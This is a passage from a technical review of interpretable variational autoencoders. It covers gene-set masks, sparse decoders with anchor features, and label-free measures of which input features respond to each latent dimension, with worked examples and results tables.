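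Each dimension is named after its gene set before training. The model can then capture variation in those genes only through that dimension, or through others whose sets contain the same genes. The sign of a latent dimension is usually arbitrary, but here the weights cannot be negative, so a higher value always means higher expression of the set's genes.

A dimension's name describes its gene list more reliably than it describes what causes those genes to vary. A dimension called "interferon signalling" summarises whatever makes its genes vary together, so another process that raised their expression would raise the dimension's value too. Seninge and colleagues checked one name against a gene outside the dimension's set. In lab-grown brain tissue, the squared correlation between the "cell cycle, mitotic" dimension and the expression of MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells, was 0.64.

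They also tested whether the model gives similar results for cells it has not seen. For each of seven types of immune cell, they trained VEGA once on all the data and once without the interferon-treated cells of that type. They then ranked the pathways by how clearly their activity differed between treated and untreated cells. On average, the two models' top 50 pathways overlapped by 72%. In a second test, they trained the model on one study, applied it to untreated cells from another, and looked for the pathways that distinguish each cell type from the rest. The overlap between the two studies was 67%. Two random sets of 50 from the 674 pathways would overlap by about 7%. The dimensions are therefore fairly stable, although a dimension with a misleading name could be just as stable.

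Many gene sets also overlap. The VAE's prior favours independent dimensions, so if two sets share most of their genes, training may use one set's dimension and leave the other's idle. A pathway can then look inactive only because a near-duplicate's dimension captures the same signal. VEGA reduces this risk with dropout, which switches off random dimensions during training so that the model cannot rely on only one of the two.

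### Missing genes and missing processes

With a fixed mask, training can shrink the weight of a gene wrongly included in a set to zero, but it cannot add a gene that was wrongly omitted, because the decoder has no connection for it. Seninge and colleagues acknowledge that their mask does not allow this kind of correction, even though databases are often incomplete or do not fit the tissue under study.

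As a partial remedy, VEGA adds a few unannotated dimensions connected to every gene. These have no names, but they capture variation that the gene sets miss, much like the residual block of an invertible network. Seninge and colleagues recommend at most 16, because more would draw information away from the annotated dimensions.

Other models treat the annotation as a first guess. An early example, *f-scLVM*, is a linear factor model that refines the gene sets while estimating which of them matter, and also infers factors with no annotation. *Encoding Domain Knowledge in Multi-view Latent Variable Models* (2022) extends the approach to data with several kinds of measurement, where annotations may cover only one kind. Its model, MuVI, uses the gene sets as priors on which weights are non-zero, so the data can override them. In the paper's tests, MuVI recovered the correct signals from gene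 sets that contained errors, though each factor still carries the name of the set it started from.

*Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (Lotfollahi, Rybakov et al., 2023) adds similar flexibility to a VAE with a linear decoder. Its model, expiMap, can connect any gene to any dimension, but it penalises the absolute size of every weight outside the annotated set. Such a weight stays at zero unless it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. A second penalty applies to all the weights of a dimension together and can switch off gene sets that are redundant or irrelevant.

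The team trained expiMap on healthy immune cells and then added cells from eight patients with lupus, some of which had been treated with interferon. The model placed the patients' untreated cells with the matching healthy cells and kept the treated ones apart. But when the team retrained the model without the five annotated gene sets that differed most between treated and untreated cells, it incorrectly mixed the two groups and no longer showed the main effect in the data.

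A further experiment tested whether expiMap could learn missing processes. The team removed the general interferon sets, the two most important B-cell sets, and all B cells from the healthy data. They then froze the trained model and added four new dimensions for the patients' cells. One had a gene list for B-cell receptor signalling, and the other three had none. The results were as follows:

- The B-cell dimension used 84 genes, 66 of them from its list. Nine of the other 18 were genes that a standard statistical test also linked to B cells.
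- Two of the free dimensions separated myeloid cells (a family of immune cells) from the others, and interferon-treated cells from untreated ones.
- The third free dimension stayed inactive for most of the training, then began to respond to dendritic cells.

The nine additional B-cell genes are only weak confirmation, because the statistical test used the same patients' data. To name the free dimensions, the team looked at which annotated cell types had unusual values and compared each dimension's 50 most important genes with existing lists. The model learned these dimensions without a gene set, but their names again came from prior semantic knowledge.

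A single linear layer also limits what these models can represent. *Biologically informed variational autoencoders allow predictive modeling of genetic and drug-induced perturbations* (Doncevic and Herrmann, 2023) builds an ontology, a hierarchy of biological terms, into the latent space and decoder. *PAUSE* mainly uses pathway models with several nonlinear layers in the encoder and the decoder. Each dimension is still named after its pathway, but when the decoder is nonlinear, a single weight no longer gives the size of the dimension's effect on a gene.

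### Learning which features belong together

Without annotation, a model can learn the mask through a penalty on each connection. *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis* (2018) does this for groups of features, such as all the sensors on one joint of a moving body. In its model, oi-VAE, each group g has its own decoder, which receives the latent representation through a matrix W⁽ᵍ⁾. The prior encourages entire columns of this matrix to become zero, and if column k is zero, dimension k has no influence on the group. The user specifies the groups but not which dimensions should affect them.

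Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, learn a separate row of the mask for every feature. Their *sparse VAE* has the decoder

xᵢⱼ ~ N( f(wⱼ ⊙ zᵢ)ⱼ , σⱼ² ).

Here xᵢⱼ is feature j of data point i, zᵢ is the latent representation, and σⱼ² is the feature's noise variance. The *selector* wⱼ has one number for each latent dimension, and ⊙ multiplies wⱼ and zᵢ entry by entry. If wⱼₖ = 0, the network f receives a zero in place of dimension k when it computes feature j, so that dimension cannot affect the feature. f can be any neural network, so the effects of the other dimensions may be nonlinear or depend on one another. All features share f, but it must run separately for each feature because the inputs differ. With 300 films as features, every training step takes 300 runs, while an ordinary VAE needs one.

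The selectors have a *spike-and-slab lasso* prior, which combines two distributions centred on zero. A narrow one, the spike, produces negligible values, and a wide one, the slab, can produce large ones. Both have the Laplace density

ψ(w) = (λ/2) exp(−λ|w|),

with a large λ₀ for the spike and a small λ₁ for the slab. A further parameter, ηₖ, is the share of features whose selectors for dimension k come from the slab. The model learns this share, so one dimension can affect many features and another only a few.

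During training, the model estimates the probability that each selector came from the slab and adjusts the selector's penalty rate to match. Suppose λ₀ = 10, λ₁ = 1 and ηₖ = ½. A selector of 0.1 has a 20% probability of coming from the slab, so its penalty rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10, or about 8.2. A selector of 1 has a 99.9% probability and a penalty rate of about 1. The prior therefore pushes small selectors towards zero but hardly shrinks large ones. An ordinary lasso would penalise both at the same rate.

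To demonstrate the method, Moran and colleagues generated 1,000 data points with seven features from two latent factors whose correlation was 0.6. Before noise, the features were

z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin(z₂) and 7z₁z₂.

In the correct mask, the first three features depend on z₁, the next three on z₂, and the last on both. The sparse VAE started with five latent dimensions and set the selectors of three to zero for every feature. The other two matched the true factors. An ordinary VAE recovered the second factor fairly well but not the first.

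### Anchor features

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues allows the decoder to be any function. Moran and colleagues restrict the decoder by assuming that every factor has at least two *anchor features*, which depend on that factor alone, through the same function. In a collection of articles, two words that appear only in articles about sport, and equally often, would be anchors for the topic "sport". The anchors do not have to be known in advance. The factors may also be correlated, unlike in many results of this kind.

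A rotation shows why anchors help. If r₁ and r₂ are the latents after a 45-degree rotation, then z₁ = (r₁ − r₂)/√2. A feature that depended only on z₁ now depends on both r₁ and r₂, so it is no longer an anchor. The rotated model can still produce the same data, but it violates the anchor assumption.

The proof has two steps. The first supposes that somebody has identified the anchors. If feature j is an anchor for factor k, any two models that fit the data equally well must predict the same value for it:

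f̃ⱼ(z̃ₖ) = f̂ⱼ(ẑₖ).

Each side contains only one latent, so if f̃ⱼ has an inverse, applying it to both sides expresses z̃ₖ as a function of ẑₖ alone. The models' latents therefore match, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each latent. An anchor such as 3z₁² is less informative because z₁ and −z₁ give the same value.

The second step finds the anchors from the covariances between features. Suppose the factors z₁ and z₂ each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6. Two anchors for z₁, each equal to z₁ plus independent noise, have a covariance of 1. Either one has a covariance of 0.6 with an anchor for z₂ and 0.68 with the mixed feature 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂. Each anchor therefore has its largest covariance with the other anchor for the same factor, which identifies the pair.

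This argument fails in two situations, which further assumptions rule out. If every article about sport also discussed politics to the same extent, the covariance between the two factors would be 1, and their anchors would look alike. A mixed feature with large weights, such as z₁ + z₂, can also be misleading, because its covariance with an anchor for z₁ is 1.6. For nonlinear decoders, the proof approximates the features as linear functions around the average latent values.

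Moran and colleagues do not prove that their training procedure finds the identified solution. The procedure never searches for anchors and relies on the prior to favour masks that contain some. The anchor assumption did not hold exactly in the demonstration, since no two features depended on a factor through the same function (z₁ and 2z₁ differ in scale). The factors were still recoverable, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but may be stricter than practice requires.

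The first step also applies to annotated masks. It assumes that the anchors' rows of the mask are known, and a correct pathway database would provide them if every pathway had genes found in no other pathway. Two pathways with identical gene lists would have no anchors, and the data could not show which name belongs to which dimension.

### What the sparse VAE found

In further simulations, Moran and colleagues varied the correlation between the two factors from 0 to 0.8, with 25 datasets at each level. The sparse VAE had higher DCI disentanglement scores than the ordinary VAE throughout. Its scores stayed stable up to a correlation of 0.4 and then declined.

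For real data, the team used film ratings from 100,000 users, with the 300 most-rated films as features, and 3,005 cells from the mouse brain, with 558 genes. On the ratings, they measured how badly each model predicted held-out users (lower is better). On the cells, they tested how well a simple classifier could predict the cell type from the latent representation. They compared the sparse VAE with other models, including non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a classical linear method:

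| Model | Prediction error, films | Cell-type accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse VAE | 170.9 | 95% |
| VAE | 175.9 | 94% |
| NMF | 198.6 | 91% |
| oi-VAE | 212.1 | 80% |

The mask therefore did not reduce accuracy on these data, and may have helped a little. The team also simulated articles whose topics were more strongly correlated in training than in testing. The sparse VAE had the lowest error in all three versions of this simulation. With the largest shift, its error was 52.4, against 54.6 for the VAE. This supports the idea that a sparse mask makes a model less likely to merge correlated factors.

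To interpret the film dimensions, the team listed the four films with the largest selectors for each. One list contained *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*, and another contained animated films such as *Monsters, Inc.* and *Toy Story 3*. A third contained three *Star Wars* films and one *Indiana Jones* film, which Moran and colleagues describe as science-fiction blockbusters of the 1980s. But *Indiana Jones* is an adventure series, and the first *Star Wars* film came out in 1977. The four films could also belong together because Harrison Ford stars in them, or because the same company made them. The selectors determine only which films are on each list, so readers choose a name for the dimension from what they know about the films.

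NMF also produced recognisable lists, including one of science-fiction films and one of animated films, so readable lists alone do not require a neural network. The sparse VAE adds better prediction and the identifiability theorem.

### Loadings from a second encoder

In linear methods such as principal component analysis, the weights that connect a dimension to the features are called *loadings*. *siVAE* (Choi, Li and Quon, 2023) obtains similar numbers from a VAE with a nonlinear decoder. It has two encoder–decoder pairs. One encodes each cell from its expression of all the genes, and the other encodes each gene from its expression in all the cells. Cell c gets a list of numbers z_c, gene f gets a list v_f of the same length, and the two decoders together predict the gene's expression in the cell.

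Nothing so far connects dimension 1 of the cells with dimension 1 of the genes. Choi and colleagues therefore reward the model if a simple product also predicts the data:

X_cf ≈ v_f1 z_c1 + v_f2 z_c2 + …

This *interpretability term* has a weight of only 0.05, so it aligns the two sets of dimensions without forcing the decoder to be linear. A gene with a large value on dimension 1 should then vary strongly along the cells' dimension 1. Unlike a mask, this approach gives every gene a loading on every dimension. In a simulation with five groups of related genes and 50 unrelated ones, the unrelated genes' loadings were close to zero.

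The team tested siVAE on 177,376 cells of 40 types from fetal livers, using two latent dimensions. They predicted each cell's type from the 80 nearest cells in the latent space. The accuracy was about the same as for an ordinary VAE and significantly higher than for LDVAE, the linear-decoder model. Setting the weight of the interpretability term to zero improved siVAE's accuracy slightly.

They also compared the loadings with attribution scores for the effect of each latent dimension on each gene. The rank correlation was 0.98 with the attribution method DeepLIFT, and the median over three such methods was 0.73. This is good evidence that the loadings describe siVAE's decoder, which the attribution methods analysed, but the comparison doesn't test whether biologists can interpret the dimensions.

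The main advantage of siVAE is speed. Training it on 1.3 million brain cells with 27,998 genes took 2.5 days. Training a VAE and then running the fastest attribution method would have taken about twice as long, based on attribution times extrapolated from shorter runs. Attribution methods slow down as either the number of genes or the number of latent dimensions grows, depending on how they run, so siVAE's advantage is greatest when both are large.

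A siVAE loading summarises a possibly curved relationship with one number, which can hide a dependence. In the sparse VAE's demonstration, the feature 3z₁² depends entirely on z₁ but rises equally on both sides of zero. The best straight line through it is flat, so siVAE's interpretability term would pull its loading towards zero, whereas the sparse VAE's selector for the same feature should be clearly non-zero. siVAE also has no special mechanism for separating factors. On handwritten digits, its loadings showed the overlapping outlines of several digits, and Choi and colleagues suggest adding a disentanglement penalty.

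### Separating a latent dimension from a known variable

Sometimes part of the variation has a known source, such as a patient's age. Märtens and Yau (2020), in *Neural Decomposition*, split the decoder for each feature into a constant and three functions of the latent dimension z and the known variable c:

f(z, c) = f₀ + f_z(z) + f_c(c) + f_zc(z, c).

The last function, the interaction, covers effects of z that change with c. Without further conditions, the split is arbitrary, because an interaction network can represent anything the simpler ones can. Märtens and Yau therefore require f_z and f_c to average to zero, and the interaction to average to zero over either variable with the other fixed.

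Suppose a gene's expression is z × c, where z ranges from −1 to 1 and c from 0 to 2. For a fixed z, the average over c is z, so the conditions assign z to the latent dimension's own effect and leave z(c − 1) as the interaction. Each feature also has three learned switches that can turn the three functions off. One can then list the genes that depend only on the latent dimension, only on age, or on both. The known variable is prior knowledge that the method uses to show what the latent dimension adds.

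### Masks over parts of an image

A fixed mask over pixels makes little sense for most photographs, because a given pixel does not mean the same thing in every image. Moran and colleagues restrict the sparse VAE to tables for this reason. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) instead learn a mask over regions in *Where and What?*. They assume that people find a dimension easier to interpret if it changes a consistent part of the image. For example, a dimension for a fringe changes the top of a face.

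Their image generator builds each image from internal maps, and each latent dimension may change these maps only inside a region built from rectangles. To learn a rectangle, the model multiplies two soft steps for the rows, one rising from 0 to 1 and one falling from 1 to 0. For five rows, multiplying (0, 0.9, 1, 1, 1) by (1, 1, 1, 0.1, 0) gives (0, 0.9, 1, 0.1, 0), which selects mainly the second and third rows. The model does the same for the columns and combines the two. The rectangles depend on the image being generated.

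On photographs of faces, the masks for hair covered the upper part of the image, and those for turning the head covered most of it. The team measured how simple the changes were by adding up the perceptual differences between neighbouring pictures in a traversal (lower is simpler). On one set of faces, the mask alone reduced this score from 33.4 to 20.4 but made the images less realistic, raising the quality score from 11.0 to 16.4 (lower is better). On another set, the scores changed little.

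The method uses no labels during training, but it relies on prior knowledge about concepts in two ways. Zhu and colleagues explicitly draw on the general tendency of human concepts to refer to limited regions. Their measure of perceptual difference also uses VGG16, an image-recognition network trained on photographs that people had labelled.

### Does each factor touch few features?

The assumption behind sparse masks fails for dSprites. A sprite can appear in many places, so the dimension for horizontal position has to affect much of the image, and the dimension for size has to act wherever the sprite is. Zhu and colleagues left out the mask for this dataset because it lowered the FactorVAE score from 83.5 to 81.5. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation across random seeds, which was 5 to 7 points, but it is consistent with how the images are generated. In photographs, lighting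 and colour saturation similarly affect almost every pixel.

The assumption is more plausible for film ratings and word counts. A taste for animated films mostly affects the ratings of animated films, and few words belong to any one topic. But these tables can also have factors that affect every column. For example, some users rate everything highly, and a long article contains more of most words.

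Gene expression data has a similar factor that affects every gene, because sequencing detects more molecules in some cells than in others. Svensson and colleagues represent this factor with a variable outside the latent representation, and Moran and colleagues adjust the data for it before training. VEGA and expiMap can also take the experimental batch, which can affect many genes, as a separate input. These models can keep their gene-specific dimensions sparse partly because their designers recognised the broad technical factors in advance and handled them separately.

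Biological processes can be broad too. One Reactome set that Lotfollahi and colleagues used, "immune system", contains 491 genes, and many genes belong to several sets. A mask can represent this overlap by putting several ones in a gene's row. The anchor assumption is stricter, because it requires every process to have at least two genes that take part in no other process. It is hard to check whether such genes exist, since an annotation may omit a gene's other roles.

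Recent single-cell models often avoid shared genes by design. *Infusing structural assumptions into dimensionality reduction for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2025) introduces a boosting autoencoder that selects a small set of genes for each dimension. One version assumes that different groups of cells have non-overlapping gene sets. *LAIOR* (2026) measures the links between genes and dimensions after training and assigns each gene only to the dimension with the strongest link. If a gene scored 0.61 on one dimension and 0.60 on another, it would appear only under the first. The resulting lists are tidy, but they don't show which genes take part in several processes.

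Both kinds of model also use annotation once the dimensions exist. LAIOR checks its gene lists against known marker genes, and *GAHIB*, another model from 2026, compares its learned dimensions with the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do. These comparisons make the dimensions easier to name but do not show whether they are better than dimensions named from the start. Lotfollahi and colleagues compared expiMap with LDVAE and scVI, a VAE with a nonlinear decoder. They measured how well each model combined datasets while preserving biological differences, and expiMap was competitive despite its restricted decoder. To compare the interpretations themselves, biologists would have to use both kinds of dimension on data where the active processes are known from an experiment.

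## Measuring which features respond to each latent dimension

A mask limits which features a latent dimension can affect, but most trained models have no mask. One can still measure the links between dimensions and features after training and collect them in an *association matrix*, which has a row for each latent dimension and a column for each input feature. In March 2026, Lang and colleagues proposed two ways to fill in this matrix, a procedure for combining matrices from repeated training runs, and an index that reduces a matrix to one number. None of these requires labels or a list of factors.

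### Turning traversals into a table

The main method is called *feature variance heterogeneity via latent traversal* (FVH-LT). It replaces the person who watches a latent traversal with a calculation:

1. Encode a data point and draw a random sample from the encoder's distribution for it.
2. Replace the sample's value in one dimension with each value on a grid, leaving the other dimensions alone.
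3. Decode every altered vector, which gives several reconstructions of the same data point.
4. For each feature, compute the variance across these reconstructions.
5. Average the variances over all data points.

This gives one row of the table, and repeating the steps for every other dimension gives the rest. A feature that responds strongly to a dimension has a large entry in that dimension's row, and the row is all zeros if the dimension has no effect on the decoder's output. The features need comparable scales, because the same masses have a variance a million times larger in grams than in kilograms.

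Suppose a decoder has two latent dimensions and three features:

x₁ = 2z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂ and x₃ = 3z₂.

Let the grid be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Its squares add up to 2.5, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of values) gives a variance of 0.625. When z₁ runs through the grid, x₁ moves twice as far, so its variance is 4 × 0.625 = 2.5. The variance of x₂ is 0.625, and x₃ does not move. The full table is:

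| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0.625 | 5.625 |

These entries are closely related to the decoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives ∂xⱼ/∂zₖ. If v is the variance of the grid, then for a short grid

sₖⱼ² ≈ v × (∂xⱼ/∂zₖ)²,

averaged over the data. For a linear decoder, as here, the relation is exact. For a curved one, a wide grid can reveal effects that the slope at a single point would miss. The feature 3z² has a slope of zero at z = 0, but its variance over the same grid is 1.97.

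Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, to w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, leaves the data unchanged but gives a different table:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.8125 |
| w₂ | 1.25 | 0 | 2.8125 |

Each column has the same total as before, but that total is divided differently between the two dimensions. Both tables are correct, because each describes the axes the model happened to learn, which FVH-LT cannot change. Someone with only the rotated table would conclude that w₁ affects every feature and that w₂ links x₁ with x₃. They also couldn't see that raising w₂ lowers x₁ and raises x₃, because variance doesn't show the direction of a change.

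### Predicting the latent dimensions from the features

Lang and colleagues' other method, *dirty block sparse regression in latent space* (DBSR-LS), analyses the encoder instead of the decoder. It uses linear regression to predict the encoder's mean for each latent dimension from the input features. It adapts a technique that Jalali and colleagues introduced in 2010 for fitting several related regressions together. Each coefficient is the sum of an entry in a table D, for links specific to one dimension, and an entry in a table B, for links that several dimensions share. The method minimises

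(1/2n) Σₖ ‖μₖ − X(Dₖ + Bₖ)‖² + λ_D Σⱼₖ |Dⱼₖ| + λ_B Σⱼ maxₖ |Bⱼₖ|.

Here n is the number of data points, μₖ contains their means on dimension k, X is the data table, and Dₖ and Bₖ are the coefficients for that dimension. In D, every coefficient adds to the penalty. In B, only each feature's largest coefficient does, so its other coefficients can be just as large without increasing the penalty.

Suppose there are five latent dimensions, λ_D = 0.1 and λ_B = 0.2. A feature with a coefficient of 0.5 on one dimension has a penalty of 0.05 in D and 0.1 in B, so the method puts it in D. If the feature has that coefficient on all five dimensions, the penalty is 0.25 in D but still 0.1 in B, so the method puts it in B. The method reports the absolute values of D as the association matrix. The signed values of D can also show which features rise and which fall.

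The division works only if λ_B is larger than λ_D but smaller than λ_D times the number of dimensions. In all the experimental settings that Lang and colleagues list, the two weights are equal. Moving every coefficient from D to B then leaves the predictions unchanged and never increases the penalty. At least one best solution therefore has an empty D, and whether the computer returns that solution or another depends on the search algorithm.

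A regression can also miss features that change in a traversal, because it measures how useful each feature is for predicting a latent dimension. In the worked example, z₁ = x₁/2 and z₂ = x₃/3, so the simplest exact prediction uses only x₁ for z₁ and x₃ for z₂. It leaves out x₂, even though x₂ responds to both dimensions. A linear regression also finds no relationship between z and the feature 3z², because z and −z give the same value.

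Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* that a latent dimension can correlate with a factor in the encoder without changing that factor in the data the decoder generates. Learning what happens when a dimension is edited therefore requires testing the decoder.

Lang and colleagues recommend FVH-LT over DBSR-LS because it makes fewer assumptions and, they argue, needs less computation. In their own timings, however, FVH-LT was usually slower. On the dataset with 100 features, FVH-LT took about 400 minutes per run and DBSR-LS about 20. On handwritten digits, they took 80 and 10 minutes. However, DBSR-LS was too computationally demanding for photographs with 12,288 input values.

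### Combining repeated runs

Averaging tables over several training runs should make them more reliable, but the dimensions arrive in a different order each time. The *greedy alignment strategy* (GAS) matches them in four steps:

1. In each run, it sorts the dimensions into two groups by their average divergence from the prior, and treats the group with the higher divergence as informative.
2. It takes the run with the most informative dimensions as the reference.
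3. It correlates each informative dimension's row with the rows of the reference run, pairs the two rows with the highest correlation, removes them and repeats until no correlation exceeds a threshold (0.5 for tables, 0.3 for digits).
4. It pairs the remaining dimensions at random.

Taking the best pair first can prevent a good match later. Suppose reference row A has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with rows 1 and 2 of another run, and reference row B has correlations of 0.85 and 0.1. GAS pairs A with 1, which leaves B without an acceptable partner. The Hungarian algorithm would pair A with 2 and B with 1, giving two good matches.

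Sorting the dimensions into two groups also assumes that some carry no information. If all of them carry information, the weaker ones still end up in the uninformative group and can be paired at random. Averaging then mixes unrelated dimensions.

### One number for separation

The *latent space separation index* (LSSI) measures how little the rows of the table overlap. One version of the paper calls it a disentanglement index, but "separation" describes it better. If Aᵢ is the row for dimension i, the formula is

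LSSI = Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖ |Aᵢ| − |Aⱼ| ‖₁ / Σᵢ<ⱼ ( ‖Aᵢ‖₁ + ‖Aⱼ‖₁ ),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values in a row and the sums run over all pairs of dimensions. The index is 1 if no two dimensions affect the same feature, and 0 if all rows are identical. For two dimensions it equals the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, which ecologists use to compare the species found at two sites.

In the worked example, the rows for z₁ and z₂ differ by 2.5 + 0 + 5.625 = 8.125. Their entries add up to 9.375, so the index is 8.125 / 9.375 = 0.867. For the rotated axes, the rows differ by only 1.25, which gives 0.133.

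The index is set to 0 in two cases, regardless of the formula. The first is when the whole table is zero, which would make the formula divide by zero. The second is when one dimension has the largest entry for every feature. Without this second rule, a model with one active dimension and nine inactive ones would get a perfect score, because an inactive row does not overlap with any other. The rule also applies to the rotated axes, where w₁'s entry is at least as large as w₂'s for every feature, so their final score is 0 instead of 0.133. If the link between w₂ and x₁ were slightly stronger, the rule would no longer apply and the score would be about 0.13.

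The corrections do not stop idle dimensions from raising the score in less extreme cases. With K dimensions, the formula is equivalent to

LSSI = 1 − 2O / ((K − 1)S),

where S is the sum of all entries and O is the total overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two entries for every feature and pair of dimensions. Adding idle dimensions leaves O and S unchanged but increases K. In one of the experiments, a model with five dimensions scored 0.842. If five more dimensions had been completely idle, the score should have risen to 1 − 0.158 × 4/9 = 0.930. The version with ten dimensions scored 0.933, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from the size of the table. The index can fairly compare only models with the same number of dimensions.

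### Factors that share features

The index is higher for z₁ and z₂ than for the rotated axes, without using any labels, because it assumes that factors affect separate features, much as sparse decoders do. When that assumption is false, the index can favor the wrong axes. If w₁ and w₂ had generated the data, a model that recovered them perfectly would score 0, while a model with the wrong axes would score 0.867.

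Two dimensions can have identical rows even when their effects are at right angles. Suppose one raises both x₁ and x₂ by 1, and the other raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1. Every variance is the same, so the index is 0. This matters because VAEs tend to produce effects that are at right angles rather than on separate features. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, explain this tendency with an analysis by Rolínek and colleagues. When a VAE has switched off the dimensions it does not need, its training pushes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian to be orthogonal near each data point. Orthogonal columns can still involve the same features. In dSprites, for example, horizontal and vertical position change many of the same pixels.

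A low index is therefore ambiguous. If a model of gene expression scored close to 0, it might have failed to separate the biological processes, or it might have separated processes that act on many of the same genes.

### Four known factors

Lang and colleagues developed the measurements together with a model, *bfVAE*, which combines the penalties of β-VAE and FactorVAE. It maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β |KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − C| − γ TC,

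where TC is the total correlation and C is a target for how much information the latent representation should carry, an idea from Burgess and colleagues. With C = 0, the model becomes a β-VAE if γ = 0 and a FactorVAE if β = 1. For tables, Lang and colleagues set β far below 1. Tables have fewer redundant features than images, so a strong penalty would remove information that the model needs.

The main comparison uses FA15, a synthetic table with 1,000 rows and 15 features generated from four factors. Each factor affects its own block of features. The team trained six models ten times each, all with five latent dimensions, and computed the LSSI from both association matrices. They also computed the β-VAE score, a supervised measure that uses the known factors. Guessing among the four factors would score about 0.25.

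| Model | LSSI (FVH-LT) | LSSI (DBSR-LS) | β-VAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.842 | 0.796 | 1.000 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.987 |
| β-VAE | 0.362 | 0.725 | 0.867 |
| FactorVAE | 0.188 | 0.359 | 0.253 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.166 | 0.260 | 0.253 |
| VAE | 0.146 | 0.321 | 0.253 |

DIP-VAE-II is a variant of DIP-VAE-I that penalises correlations between the sampled latents instead of their means.

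bfVAE comes first in every column, but the settings account for part of its lead. The VAE and FactorVAE used β = 1, while bfVAE used 0.002 or less, so their penalty on the divergence was at least 500 times stronger. Both collapsed, meaning that their latent dimensions carried almost no information. A model that has collapsed neither separates the factors nor reconstructs the data well. Lang and colleagues conclude that bfVAE offers a better overall trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction under the settings they examined, but beating these two models is weak support for that. The β-VAE makes a fairer comparison because it used the same β as bfVAE. The added penalty on total correlation raised the LSSI from 0.362 to 0.842 with FVH-LT, but only from 0.725 to 0.796 with DBSR-LS.

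The index agrees only partly with the supervised score. With FVH-LT, it ranks the top three models in the same order, and the other three are tied on the supervised score. With DBSR-LS, it ranks the β-VAE above DIP-VAE-I, reversing their order on the supervised score. The gaps between models also differ in size. DIP-VAE-I's supervised score is 0.987, almost level with bfVAE's, but its FVH-LT index is only 0.500.

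Averaging across runs explains much of that difference. Lang and colleagues also give the FVH-LT tables for individual runs, and applying the formula to these gives much higher scores than the published ones, which come from the averaged tables. Two of the ten DIP-VAE-I runs score about 0.78 and 0.81, compared with the published 0.500, and one of the β-VAE runs scores about 0.70, compared with 0.362. The individual runs separated the features fairly well but in different ways, so averaging obscured the separation. bfVAE's high score therefore shows that its runs give similar results, and also that its dimensions are separate.

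The supervised score is also imperfect. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) tested such metrics on data in which one factor is a function of another, and found that they do not distinguish how well one factor predicts another from how well a representation separates them. When two factors together determined a third, none of the metrics detected the redundancy. Agreement with a supervised score is therefore most informative when the factors are independent. Ordinary factor analysis assumes this independence, but real data often lack it.

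With ten latent dimensions instead of five, bfVAE still used only the necessary dimensions, while DIP-VAE-I used too many and its index fell to 0.432. DIP-VAE-I's objective pushes the variance of every dimension's mean towards 1, which makes it hard to leave any dimension unused.

Two larger synthetic datasets have six factors each. FA24 has 10,000 rows and 24 features, and FA100 has 50,000 rows and 100 features. In both, the FVH-LT tables for bfVAE closely matched the true links between factors and features, and no idle dimension appeared to be active. All three datasets come from factor analysis, a linear model, so they suit both methods well. They contain no curved relationships, which the linear regression in DBSR-LS would miss, and the separate blocks in FA15 raise the index.

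The two methods gave broadly similar results, though they were not always applied to the same models. On FA15, for example, Lang and colleagues used β = 0.002 and γ = 0.3 for FVH-LT, but β = 0.001 and γ = 0.2 for DBSR-LS. The similarity suggests that the structure persists under small changes in training, but it is weaker evidence of how closely the two methods would agree on a single model.

### Scores that compare runs directly

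The LSSI has predecessors that also work without known factors. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, generate pairs of images that differ in one latent dimension and measure how closely that dimension is related to the visible change. Their score correlated well with supervised metrics and does not require dimensions to affect separate features.

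Duan and colleagues make agreement between runs the basis of their score, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking* (UDR). They assume that disentangled models of the same data resemble one another, while entangled models are each entangled in a different way. UDR trains several models that differ only in their random seed and compares every informative dimension in one with every informative dimension in another, ignoring order and sign. A dimension gets a high score if it closely matches exactly one dimension in the other model. If R is a dimension's similarity to each dimension there, its score is

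(max R)² / ΣR.

Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.81, whereas 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.3. The score for two models is the average of these values over the informative dimensions of both, and a model's final score is the median of its pairwise scores.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, covering six types of VAE, six settings of each, 50 seeds and three datasets. Where the factors were known, UDR selected good models about as well as supervised scores did. In the experiment with 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues had found no label-free quantity that reliably selected good models, but they had examined each model separately. UDR takes a lot of compute because it requires many training runs. It also depends on VAEs learning the same axes in different runs, so it measures statistical, not structural, identifiability.

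UDR avoids a weakness of the supervised scores, which treat only one set of factors as correct. A model can represent colour by hue, saturation and brightness or by amounts of red, green and blue. Duan and colleagues regard both as valid, but a model gets a lower supervised score if its factors differ from those in the labels.

### Wine and football

The white wine data cover 4,898 wines with 11 chemical measurements and a quality rating from expert tasters. Lang and colleagues trained bfVAE with six latent dimensions, and FVH-LT gave these results:

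| Dimension | Features with strong responses | Interpretation by Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed acidity, citric acid, pH | Acidity |
| 2 | Chlorides | None beyond the feature |
| 3 | Volatile acidity | None beyond the feature |
| 4 | Free sulphur dioxide, sulphates | Preservatives |
| 5 | Density, alcohol, residual sugar, total sulphur dioxide | Flavour |
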